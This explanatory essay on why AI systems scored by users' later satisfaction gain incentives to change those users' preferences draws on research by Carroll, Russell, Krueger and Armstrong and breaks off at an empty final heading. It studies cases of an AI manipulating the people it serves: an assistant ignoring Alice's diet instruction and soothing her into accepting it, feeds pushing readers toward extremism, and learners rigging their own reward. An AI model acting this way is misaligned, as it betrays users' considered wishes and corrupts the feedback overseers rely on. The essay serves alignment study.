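# Incentives for AI systems to change the preferences of the people they serve

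## What it means to serve someone whose preferences can change

Designers often judge an AI system by whether the person it serves ends up pleased. But people's preferences change over time, and the system's own behavior can change them. The system can therefore score well either by giving the person what they want or by changing what they want until they are content with what they get. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the second way with an invented case. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and during training it has learned that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat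 well. So it ignores her original instruction, soothes her worries, and supports her usual bad diet, which she comes to eat without guilt.

In this example, Alice is truly satisfied at the end and would say the assistant had served her well. But the Alice who gave the instruction might be horrified and call what happened manipulation. AI researchers call a system "aligned" when it acts according to the preferences of its principal, the person it is meant to serve. Whether Alice's assistant is aligned therefore depends on whether its principal is the earlier Alice or the later one.

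### Present wants, later wants and a person's good

Serving Alice could mean acting on what she wants now, acting on what she will want later, or doing what is good for her. Usually all three call for the same action. Someone who orders a taxi for six o'clock will normally still want it at six, and be no worse off for taking it.

What Alice wants now can conflict with what she wants later, even if the assistant does nothing to influence her. In a milder version of the case, she changes her mind and tells the assistant to forget the diet and order fast food. Refusing would override an adult's decision about her own dinner, but obeying would abandon the one instruction she gave in anticipation of this moment. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) finds the same difficulty in medicine, where people's preferences about treatment and end-of-life care often change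 dramatically once they are seriously ill.

Always siding with the earlier person would be a mistake, because people learn. Russell separates preference *update* from preference *change*. A woman who avoids durian, a strong-smelling fruit, may love it when she first tastes it. She has updated, because she now knows more about what she liked all along. Preference change involves no such evidence, and Russell's extreme examples are drugs and brain surgery. Only an update gives a good reason to trust the later verdict, but the two can look alike from the outside. Alice might say that she has learned not to fret about food, and an observer would need to know something about how she came to think so to tell whether she had learned anything.

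What is good for Alice is also separate from what she wants. Fast food could harm her health even if she had always wanted it and was content with it. A designer who aims at the user's good therefore has to define that good. Russell raises this problem about *Nudge*, in which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe ways of arranging choices so that people live longer, healthier and better lives. He observes that each nudge rests on a particular definition of a better life, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are entitled to their own preferences. A designer who goes by what people say they want avoids this problem, but again has to decide when to ask them, because their answers can change.

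### Objectives, rewards and horizons

An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximize. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation. In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), a video interview, Russell uses a thermostat as an example of a very simple agent. Its whole policy is to turn the heater off if the room is too hot and on if it is too cold. Alice's assistant also has a policy, but nobody could write it out because it has to cover everything she might ask.

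A reward function assigns a number to each outcome. For the assistant, this might be a rating out of ten that Alice enters every evening. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to higher rewards become more frequent. If the assistant tries reassuring Alice and her ratings rise, training will strengthen that behavior, even if no programmer thought of it.

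A system's incentive to change someone depends heavily on its optimization horizon, the number of future steps that count toward its score. Researchers call a system with a horizon of one step myopic. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Alice gives a rating of 6 every evening if the assistant encourages her to cook. If it reassures her instead, she gives a 3 on the first evening, because she asked for help and got platitudes, and a 9 on every later evening, once her worries have faded. Encouragement scores higher over one evening, 6 to 3, but the totals tie at 12 over two evenings, and reassurance leads 21 to 18 over three and by more after that. The longer horizon therefore gives the system a reason to change Alice, even though it sounds like the more caring way to build an assistant.

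### Why the person's later verdict becomes the measure

Designers depend on Alice's ratings because nobody can write down everything she wants and make that the objective. Russell's example in the interview is an instruction to fix the acidification of the oceans. A catalytic reaction might do this very efficiently but consume a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which would kill everyone over several hours. If the designer adds a clause about oxygen, a side effect might poison the fish, and a clause about fish would still leave out the seaweed. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's view that it is impossible to put every goal, exception and caveat into a reward function with the right weight, or even to know what the right ones are.

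People want something closer to "do what I mean" from a capable assistant, and the practical test is whether they are pleased with the result. This test has an advantage over any list written in advance, because people will object to dead fish even if nobody thought to mention fish. The drawback is that they judge the result after the system has already had its effect on them.

Chatbot developers collect such verdicts as human ratings. Typically, people score or compare a model's answers, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Carroll and colleagues object that existing methods of this kind represent a person's preferences by a single reward function that never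 changes. That simplification is harmless for a one-off question about train times, but it is harder to defend for an assistant that talks to the same person every day for months, because earlier conversations may have partly shaped the preferences behind that person's ratings.

### What clicks and watch time stand for

Recommender systems can infer users' preferences without asking about them. Vendrov and Nixon define these systems as software that helps users choose among many items, usually by narrowing them down to a small set. Their central examples are the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and Netflix. *Recommended Selves* (2026) explains that most social media recommenders rank posts for a user based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Engagement covers whatever the platform can count, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. Ranking posts by predicted engagement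 treats a click as a sign that the user wants to see the thing clicked on. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) uses the economists' term for this, "revealed preference".

Clicks are easy to collect because nobody has to fill in a form, but they are a crude guide to what people like. YouTube learned in 2011 that people don't always watch the videos they click on, and added watch time to its signals in 2012. But people also watch things they would rather not be offered again. Participants in research by the Mozilla Foundation described "guilty pleasures" and clickbait of this sort. One of the young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had once liked a conspiracy theory post and then received an unwanted flood of similar ones.

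Platforms have responded by asking users more directly. In a guide to its recommendations, YouTube treats click-through rate as a measure of a video's appeal and average viewing time as a measure of engagement. It measures satisfaction separately, through likes, dislikes and surveys. The surveys are meant to capture how viewers feel as well as what they do, according to Beaupré, a YouTube representative quoted in Search Engine Journal.

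These improvements would catch the guilty pleasures but not what happened to Alice, who would give her assistant five stars. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a recommender could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, provided the user stayed engaged. It could also do well on a satisfaction survey that the user took after the overwriting. The paper reports that recommenders were traditionally myopic, aiming at what the user wants at the moment, but that companies increasingly optimize for long-term engagement, typically through reinforcement learning. This makes the problem more pressing, because a longer horizon brings the user's future tastes into the calculation. Even myopic recommenders, however, can influence users in systematically undesirable ways.

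### Russell's early statement of the worry

*Unknowable Manipulators* (2017) raised the possibility before Russell's book did, with a hypothetical feed algorithm that disturbs a user's sleep because tired people buy more energy drinks. It acknowledges that the drinks might then help a tired student get a better grade. Russell's example in *Human Compatible*, published two years later, is a social media feed that maximizes click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it shows. He says the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. The system can then supply items that the user is likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click.

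A feed can get more clicks by making a reader more predictable, even if the reader then likes fewer articles. In another invented example, a moderate reader clicks on half of all political articles, whichever side they come from, so the feed gets 50 clicks per 100 articles however it chooses them. A partisan clicks on nine in ten articles from one side and none from the other. The partisan would click on only 45 of 100 articles split evenly between the sides, but on 90 of 100 if they all came from the favored side. The feed therefore gains 40 clicks per 100 articles by turning the moderate into a partisan and showing only that side.

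Russell limits the claim in an endnote. A simple program that learns to predict clicks from past data may not have this effect unless the company uses it within A/B testing, which means trying out rival versions on users and keeping the one that does better. The company could then end up choosing a version that changes users, without anyone having intended it. Russell writes that reinforcement learning algorithms will have the effect if they keep track of the user's state, either explicitly or through the history of interactions. The same is true of bandit algorithms, a simpler family that learns by trying options and favoring those that get better results.

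The book treats the effect as having already happened and lists the resurgence of fascism among its consequences, but the passage gives no measurements of users to support this. Russell was more guarded in the World Economic Forum interview, where he said that outsiders can't see the facts held inside the social media companies, and that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". His argument is stronger as an account of what a click-maximizing objective rewards than as a history of what feeds have done to politics.

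Later in the book he makes the point more generally, writing that a machine might deliberately set out to modify human preferences "to make the preferences easier to satisfy". Preferences are easier to satisfy when they are more predictable. They are also easier to satisfy when they are less demanding, as when Alice gives up on her health and settles for reassurance.

Russell thinks that forbidding machines to affect anyone's preferences would not work, because every experience can change what a person wants and any useful machine changes people's experiences. He also would not want such a ban. He says in the interview that reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences, and that people generally approve of how university and travel change someone but disapprove of how cults do. He does not have a good general way to tell the welcome changes from the unwelcome ones. Asking the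 people affected may not help, because users whom a feed has turned into extremists believe, he says, that their new views are right and that they were deluded before.

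## Why scoring an AI by later satisfaction rewards changing the person

Alice's assistant and the feed that turns moderates into partisans are both cases of a single argument, which has four premises:

1. The score depends on the person's state when they judge.
2. The system's actions affect that state.
3. Some states are easier to satisfy than others.
4. The process that trains the system is strong enough to find this out and make use of it.

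If all four hold, and the gain from changing the person outweighs the loss, the system will tend to change people because its objective rewards doing so. This can happen even if the designers don't intend it and the system doesn't misunderstand anyone. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trace the problem to the fact that designers care how a system raises its score but usually specify only the score. They point out that training on human feedback does not solve this, because a system can also get better feedback by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

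Almost any useful system affects the people it serves. The argument also assumes that training will lead the system to discover and exploit this effect, which is less certain because it depends on details that differ between systems.

### The score depends on the person's state when they judge

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to maximize whatever reward function someone wrote an hour ago and put in an envelope. The agent can try to find out what the envelope contains, but it cannot change it. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope will contain an hour from now, the agent can write its own reward function and put that in. The rating that Alice will enter this evening is like the second case because it is not yet fixed. The assistant cannot enter the rating itself, but it can influence what Alice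 enters by talking to her during the day.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a learning method could treat Alice's ratings as noisy evidence and see through her passing moods to a settled preference underneath. Either the method would have to correct for every bias in her feedback, or she would have to give unbiased feedback. Current methods are far from correcting for every bias. They can infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, and learning people's biases has been shown to be impossible in general. Unbiased feedback would require a judge in ideal conditions, fully informed and calm, and the philosopher Roderick Firth thought that such an observer would have to be omniscient. Carroll and colleagues also question whether a person has a single "true reward function". Even if everyone does, the premise still holds, because training uses the rating that Alice actually enters.

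Some designs don't score an AI by later satisfaction. A developer could learn a model of Alice's preferences in January and score the assistant by that model all year, so her satisfaction in June would not affect the score. If the developer retrains the model on fresh ratings, her later satisfaction counts again. If not, the assistant keeps serving the preferences Alice had in January, even after she has changed her mind for good reasons. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that people's circumstances change too, so a system that holds its users to their past preferences will suit those circumstances less and less well.

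### What in the person changes

The second premise needs little defense, because an assistant that had no effect on Alice would be of no use to her. The effect is not bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. People would want such a system because its warnings, when it works well, make its predictions false by helping drivers avoid the collisions. It is harder to say exactly what has changed in a person whose ratings have gone up.

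Suppose Alice's ratings rise from 6 to 9. She may have stopped caring much about a long and healthy life. Or she may still want one but now believe that diet makes little difference to it. Her wants and beliefs may also be unchanged, and she may just be in a good mood after half an hour of kind words. Or she may think as poorly of the advice as ever but have picked up the habit of giving a 9 to anything polite. The assistant's score is the same in all these cases, but their effects on Alice are very different. A doctor could correct the false belief in five minutes and the mood would pass by morning, while a lost concern for her health might never return. Carroll and colleagues' original story, in which the assistant soothes her worries, fits the first three explanations equally well.

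Beliefs and wants are especially hard to separate from the outside. Krueger and colleagues cite research showing that people found a fake news story more believable after seeing it, and they presume that this also makes people more interested in such stories. A recommender's log would record only the added interest. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe that reward functions, whether learned or written by hand, often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. For example, an assistant might learn that Alice values salad, which she does because she believes it is good for her. Talking her out of that belief would also stop her valuing salad, without changing what she ultimately cares about.

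Carroll and colleagues think a change in a person's beliefs alone should generally not count as a change in their reward function. But they warn that modeling beliefs separately does not solve the problem, because the designer still has to choose an objective that the system cannot increase by making Alice's beliefs worse. It might work to rate everything as she would if her beliefs were correct, but then someone has to decide which beliefs are correct.

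#### An attempt to change only what people say

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people express preferences without changing what they value. An algorithm that infers a reward function from people's choices has to assume something about how their choices depend on it. A common assumption is that people comparing two stretches of behavior prefer the one with the higher partial return, meaning the one that collected more reward. A rival assumption is that they prefer the one with less regret, which is the shortfall from the best available choices. Winning a lottery has a higher partial return than losing it, but under the regret assumption buying the ticket was a mistake either way. The team tried to make people fit the algorithm's assumption, whereas other researchers had looked for the assumption that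 best describes people.

The participants learned a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, earning points for actions such as picking up coins and reaching the destination and losing points for each move. Then they compared pairs of routes. In the first experiment, 39 people saw each route's partial return on the screen, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but those who saw one shifted their choices toward it. In the second experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and let them practice with feedback. Each group had ten people, and their choices again shifted clearly.

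The third experiment changed only the wording of the question, with nine people in each group. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" One alternative asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and the other asked which path reflected better decision-making. The effects were small, and only the wording about outcomes produced a statistically significant shift.

This kind of influence was hard to direct. People who had learned to judge by partial return kept doing so in a new game with a spaceship, but people who had learned to judge by regret did not, perhaps because the calculation had tired them out. In a version with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the researchers reworded the question to push people toward a third way of judging, but the only significant shift was toward regret instead. Still, in most comparisons, reward functions learned from influenced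 answers led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from ordinary answers.

These results show that people's stated preferences can change without a change in their values. But the values stayed fixed largely because the researchers had supplied them. Participants were scoring routes by the rules of a game they had just learned, and had no prior convictions about coins and tunnels that the training could change. The results therefore don't show that similar training would leave values alone in ordinary life. Someone who spends eight hours a day at work grading answers by their immediate outcomes might start to judge other things that way.

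For the second premise, however, it hardly matters which side of the line a change falls on, because the algorithm receives only people's answers. If those answers are also the score, a system could raise its score by teaching people to answer differently, which may be much easier than changing what they care about. People's answers can also shift when no one is trying to shift them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators who believed their responses would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it norms they thought it should have.

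### Some states are easier to satisfy than others

Armstrong and colleagues give an example of the third premise. A child is torn between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and will adopt whichever ambition a parent recommends. The mother would recommend banking and the father medicine. The banker's ambition is easier to satisfy, so it would bring the child a reward of 10, while the doctor's would bring a reward of 1. If the child wants as much reward as possible, by the standard of whichever ambition it adopts, it should ask the mother. They call this kind of learning process *riggable* because the learner's choices affect, on average, which reward function it ends up with.

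They then add a penalty of one point for asking the mother, whichever ambition results. Asking her now yields 9 by the banker's standard, where asking the father would have yielded 10, and 0 by the doctor's standard, where asking the father would have yielded 1. So asking the mother is worse by both standards the child might adopt. A child who maximizes the final score asks her anyway, because that score is 9 if it ends up with the banker's standard and 1 if it ends up with the doctor's. An incentive to change someone's preferences can therefore be strong enough to lead to a choice that is worse by both the old preferences and the new ones.

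The 10 and the 1 may not be comparable. The banker's points and the doctor's points measure success at different things, and Alice may use the scale more generously after the assistant has worked on her. This makes it hard to claim that she is better off at 9 than she was at 6. It does not weaken the incentive, though, because the training process adds up the numbers regardless of what they mean. The premise is false only if every state the system could bring about yields the same score, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

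Being easy to satisfy can be good for a person, and someone who learns to enjoy cheap food may be lucky. Whether the incentive favors teaching people or leaving them ignorant depends on the case. Suppose an app recommends wine and is scored by the user's rating of each bottle. If it taught the user to taste well, the user would notice faults in bottles that used to seem fine, and the ratings might fall. The objective would then favor leaving the user ignorant. If a trained palate instead finds more to enjoy, the same objective favors teaching. The objective doesn't distinguish education from manipulation, so it can reward manipulation that raises ratings and discourage education that lowers them.

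### An incentive that is present may not be pursued

The first three premises show only that a system *could* score better by changing people. Krueger and colleagues define terms for discussing whether it would learn to do so. An incentive for some behavior is *present* to the extent that the behavior would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behavior more often than chance would explain, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

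Suppose a news feed's owners judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. If some users are harder to predict than others, the feed would become more accurate if those users left, even if no one's preferences changed. A myopic algorithm never learns how today's articles affect who comes back tomorrow, so this incentive stays hidden. But engineers might add an outer process that trains many versions of the algorithm side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst with copies of the best. That process can favor versions that happen to drive away unpredictable users, which reveals the incentive. The feed still might not drive users away, because it may be too hard to learn which articles do so, or because changing the interests of the users who stay may improve accuracy more. In Krueger and colleagues' simulations, only recommenders that were already fairly accurate exploited an incentive of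 this kind.

Researchers routinely hide incentives from models. A model would do better on a test if it could train on the test questions, so researchers keep the questions out of its training. But people may not know what is keeping an incentive hidden. A company could watch its feed for a year, see no sign of it changing anyone, and still not know whether the incentive is absent, hidden, or too hard for the current model to exploit. If the company then adopted a new training method to improve accuracy, that method might reveal the incentive even though the objective had stayed the same.

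Krueger and colleagues also caution that removing an incentive for a behavior does not prohibit the behavior. A system with nothing to gain from changing Alice may still change her by accident. They often prefer such a system to one with an incentive to keep people's preferences as they are, because nobody should want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

#### Does a trained system want its reward?

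Some alignment researchers reject the assumption that a trained system will pursue a high score. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more frequent, but the resulting system may not care about reward or plan to get more of it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people do not try to have as many as possible. Someone who knows that a drug would feel wonderful can refuse to try it because it would wreck the things they care about now. Similarly, an assistant trained on Alice's ratings might end up caring about well-planned meals, or about nothing at all, rather than the ratings.

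The objection is sound against the view that a trained system by definition wants reward, but the fourth premise doesn't require that view. If soothing replies happen to earn Alice's assistant higher ratings, training strengthens those replies whether or not the assistant represents the ratings or aims to change her. The objective selects the behavior, much as a company selects a version of its feed through A/B tests without knowing why that version did better.

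The objection narrows the range of behavior one should expect. Training can strengthen only behavior that occurs during training. A chatbot can easily produce reassurance by chance, but it is unlikely to produce a year-long campaign to alter someone's idea of a good life that way unless each step is rewarded. A system that aimed at its score could plan such a campaign without having practiced it, so it matters a great deal whether reinforcement learning produces systems of that kind. This is more likely for language models than for agents that start from nothing, because a language model has been trained on text about rewards and scores before reinforcement learning begins. If it already sometimes reasons about how to score well, training can strengthen that reasoning.

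### Why "do what I mean" does not escape the argument

One response is to ask for a system that acts on what people mean, not on the literal instruction or the eventual rating. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* defines this as the ability to make better plans from an explicit model of what the user wants or believes, and it distinguishes several levels. A system at the bottom has no such model. Told to cure cancer, it might propose plans that remove the cancer and kill the patient, and people would have to veto them one at a time. A system at the next level has some background knowledge of what people consider important. This handles Russell's example of the oceans well, because if that knowledge includes the fact that people value fish, the instruction doesn't need to mention them.

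It does not solve the problem in Alice's case, because the assistant's developers still need a way to determine what she meant when she asked for help to "eat better". If they ask her six months later, she may say that she had really wanted to stop feeling bad about food. She may have discovered this about her original request, or she may be reading into it an outlook that the assistant spent six months producing. If the developers judge the assistant by her later account, it can score well by influencing that account. The four premises therefore apply to statements about meaning as well as to ratings.

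The record would not show that anything was wrong, either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we define alignment as satisfying expressed preferences, we cannot distinguish systems that respect human agency from systems that obtain compliance by shaping what people want. Alice would say an assistant did what she meant whether it had understood her perfectly or talked her into a new understanding of herself.

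#### Asking the person to confirm

The assistant could ask Alice to confirm its interpretation before it acts, which helps with honest misunderstandings. But the assistant can also influence Alice's judgment when she confirms, and it chooses when to ask and how to word the question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that even a change of wording can shift answers a little. Asking Alice to approve how the assistant asks its questions would not solve this, because the assistant could influence that approval too.

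Armstrong and colleagues tested what happens when a learner's reward depends on the answers it collects. They put the child's dilemma on a small grid, with money to the north for a banker, a stethoscope to the south for a doctor, and a parent on either side. Each move subtracted 0.1 points. In one version, the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent learned to walk to the mother, get her answer and come back for the money, scoring 9.5. It would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money if the full banker's reward hadn't required her answer, even though that answer was already certain.

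In another version, both parents were certain to say "doctor". Until the agent asked, its reward was an even mixture of the banker's and the doctor's, so it never asked. It went straight to the money and earned 4.9 under the mixed reward. Under the doctor's reward, which both parents would have given it, the same path earned −0.1, while walking to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

According to Armstrong and colleagues, asking is real learning when the answer depends only on facts that the learner cannot change. They call such a process *uninfluenceable*. For example, if a child's parents are certain to agree on a career for the child, but the child doesn't know which one, then asking either parent reveals the right career.

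A learner can have an incentive to change what it is rewarded for even when the change leaves the average outcome the same. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded when its opponent wins instead. Either way, the chance that it ends up with a reward for a white victory is one half. It makes the swap because losing on purpose is far easier than winning. Similarly, a diet assistant with many users might talk people who struggle with diets out of wanting one, and talk an equal number who find dieting easy into it. The share of users who want to diet would stay the same, but each person the assistant persuaded would now have the preference that is easier to satisfy.

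Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that uninfluenceable learning has a drawback. If people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer has to work out a great deal rigorously in advance. But being able to correct the assistant partway through is one of the main reasons to have it ask Alice questions.

#### Understanding an objection without acting on it

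Greater intelligence would not by itself prevent this, even if the system knew that Alice would object. A system's predictions about people and its objective are separate parts of its design, and improving the predictions does not change the objective. The agent that never asked its parents is a small example. In its world both answers were certain, and it avoided asking because of what those answers would be.

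An assistant that understood Alice very well would predict that, on the day of her request, she would be horrified to learn how things will turn out. If its objective is her ratings, her horror matters to its plan only if it would lower a rating. It could use the prediction to avoid a complaint by changing its tone gradually instead of telling her on the first day to stop worrying. Con artists, too, are often better at deceiving people because they understand what their victims would object to.

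Chatbots usually act on what people mean, which is good evidence that training can produce this habit, but weaker evidence about cases like Alice's. In a short task, doing what someone meant and doing what they will later approve of are nearly always the same, so good ratings on such tasks would reinforce either habit equally. For the assistant to give weight to Alice's objection, and not merely predict it, the designer has to include that objection in the objective. This requires deciding whether Alice's view on the first day counts, or her view after she has come to accept fast food.

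## A formal model of preferences that an AI can influence

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. Because it has only one reward function, an MDP cannot directly represent that Alice would rate the same dinner differently on the first day and six months later. Carroll and colleagues extended the MDP to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), which allows for this change.

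### One reward function for each state of the person

A DR-MDP adds a set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state, written θ (theta), covers everything about the person that affects how they rate an outcome, including their preferences, beliefs and mood. The model combines these because methods for learning reward functions from human feedback do too.

At each step, the world is in a state *s*, the person is in a cognitive state θ, and the system takes an action *a*. From these, the transition rule gives the probability of each combination of next world state and next cognitive state. A single action can therefore both put a salad in front of Alice and change how she feels about salad.

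Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*), which is the rating a person in that cognitive state would give to the system taking action *a* in state *s* and bringing about state *s′*. In practice, it is whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person's feedback while they are in cognitive state θ. Carroll and colleagues remark that running such a method on the same person twice, eighty years apart, would almost certainly give different results.

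A person in one cognitive state can also rate steps that will happen while they are in another. On the first day, Alice can rate an assistant's ordering her fast food in six months' time, even if she will be happy to eat it by then. But she cannot directly rate the change in herself, because the formula for the reward functions includes the next state of the world but not her next cognitive state. If she objects to being changed, she can express this only by giving a low rating to the actions that change her.

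The model assumes that the designer knows all these reward functions and how the person moves between them. No real designer knows this, but the assumption is useful because any difficulty that remains cannot be due to ignorance about the person.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob can be in one of two cognitive states, natural or influenced, and nothing else in the world changes. Showing him conspiracy theories puts him in the influenced state at the next step, while doing nothing puts him in the natural state, even if he was a conspiracy theorist before.

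In his natural state, Bob rates the system at 10 for doing nothing and −100 for showing him conspiracy theories. In his influenced state, he rates it at −100 for doing nothing and 100 for showing them. Suppose the system runs for three steps. If natural Bob rates all three steps, doing nothing throughout scores 30 and showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores −300. If influenced Bob rates them, the scores are −300 and 300.

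Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best according to every reachable reward function. A reward function is reachable if at least one policy could bring the person to a cognitive state with that reward function. If all the reachable functions favor the same policy, that policy is the natural choice; otherwise, the designer has to choose an objective that determines whose ratings count and when.

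The paper compares eight such objectives, and one of them, *real-time reward*, is especially relevant to recommender systems. It rates each step by the reward function the person has at that step and adds up the ratings:

U<sub>RT</sub> = R<sub>θ<sub>0</sub></sub>(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>) + R<sub>θ<sub>1</sub></sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>) + … , for as many steps as the horizon *H* allows.

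A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximize clicks in effect maximizes this sum, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) connect Russell's worry about social media feeds to such systems.

Bob starts in his natural state, so he rates the first influencing action at −100. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist and rates the same action at 100.

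| Steps that count | Do nothing throughout | Influence throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Over *H* steps, doing nothing scores 10*H* and influencing Bob scores 100*H* − 200, so influencing him scores higher when there are at least three steps. At ten steps, the totals are 100 and 800. Mixed policies do no better. For example, waiting one step before influencing Bob scores only 10 over three steps.

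Natural Bob objects to all three influencing actions, but the sum includes only his objection to the first. His rating of −100 may be too mild. If he understood that the first action would lead to many more, he could rate it low enough to outweigh all the later gains. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings to protect his way of life, and natural Bob would have to lower his again. This contest has no end, so the designer cannot use it to determine which numbers are right.

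They also apply the same numbers to a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100, but once a nudge has energized her, she rates further nudges at 100. Many people who would want to protect Bob would approve of nudging Diana, although it might be paternalistic. The two cases are mathematically identical, so an objective that uses only their structure and ratings cannot treat them differently.

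### What counts as influence

People's preferences would change even if no AI system existed, so the model needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has the option of doing nothing at every step. The natural shift is how the person's cognitive state would develop if the system always did nothing. Since chance can affect this development, the natural shift is represented as a set of probabilities for the possible sequences of cognitive states. A policy *influences* the person if it changes those probabilities.

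An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy for it influences the person. If even one optimal policy leaves the natural shift as it was, there is no influence incentive, because the system could get the top score without influencing the person. For Bob, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at three steps but not at one or two.

Under these definitions, influence can be good or bad. It also includes preventing a change that would have happened naturally, as when an assistant keeps a teenager's taste in music fixed for ten years.

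The definitions also cover side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions change the person, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though changing the person doesn't raise the score. Definitions based on causal diagrams would usually count this influence as an accident.

An influence incentive can exist even when a person's reward functions agree about what the system should do. In another of the paper's examples, a person in their original state rates the system doing nothing at 5 and the influencing action at 0. In the changed state, they rate these at 25 and 20. They prefer to be left alone in both states, so the situation is not normatively ambiguous. But over two steps, doing nothing scores 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing the person and then doing nothing scores 0 + 25 = 25. The system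 gains by moving the person to a state in which they rate both actions higher. The child in Armstrong and colleagues' example has a similar incentive when choosing which parent to ask.

An AI can also influence preferences gradually and without persuasion. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person comes to enjoy whichever job they do, and gets a small bonus for doing the job they enjoy. Each soup needs three onion deliveries but only one plate delivery, so someone who enjoys delivering onions can collect more bonuses. If the person starts out enjoying only plates, a robot that maximizes real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and starts carrying onions.

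### Why a long enough horizon makes influence optimal

Bob's numbers are invented, so his case proves only that an influence incentive can exist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general theorem. It applies when a person has two cognitive states, the original one and a changed one, and can never return to the original after leaving it. The system must be able to cause the change by taking a particular influencing action in a situation it can reach. The theorem also requires the model to be deterministic, with finitely many states and actions.

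The theorem compares a long-run average of real-time reward per step that the system can earn after influencing the person with the best such average it can earn if it never does. If the average after influence is higher, every policy that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough horizon influences the person.

This is because the system loses points once by influencing Bob but gains points at every later step. Suppose Bob could never recover. The first influencing action would lose the system 110 points, because it would get −100 instead of 10. Each later step would gain it 90, because it would get 100 instead of 10. Two later steps would more than make up the loss, so influence gives a higher total once the horizon is at least three steps. If natural Bob rated the first action at −10,000, the system would need 112 later steps, or a horizon of 113. A stronger objection increases the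 horizon needed, but a long enough horizon outweighs any fixed objection.

The proof constructs a policy that goes as quickly as possible to the place where it can influence the person, does so, and then earns the higher average reward. In a finite world without chance, a policy with fixed rules must eventually repeat the same cycle of states, so its long-run average exists. The steps before the cycle, including any that lower the total reward, do not affect that average. The constructed policy's lead over any policy that never influences the person therefore keeps growing with the horizon. Since there are finitely many such policies, some horizon is long enough for it to beat them all.

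This last step considers only policies that ignore how much time is left. A policy that uses this information can do somewhat better, for instance by taking a quick gain at the final step. But in a finite deterministic world, this extra gain has a fixed limit that doesn't grow with the horizon, so the theorem still holds.

The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. It doesn't cover the original Bob, because he recovers as soon as the system does nothing, although the table shows that influencing him is also worthwhile for the system. Real people often drift back toward their old views, and the system may have to keep influencing them to prevent this. If that lowers the ratings enough, influence may never be worthwhile. The theorem also doesn't cover people who have more than two cognitive states or who react unpredictably.

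The theorem also gives no figure for "long enough", which could be longer than anyone uses the product. Many learning systems have no fixed cutoff and give each step somewhat less weight than the one before. With Bob's original numbers and no end date, influencing him is worthwhile only if each step has more than 55 percent of the weight of the previous one. The theorem describes the best policy, which training may not find.

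### What a longer horizon changes

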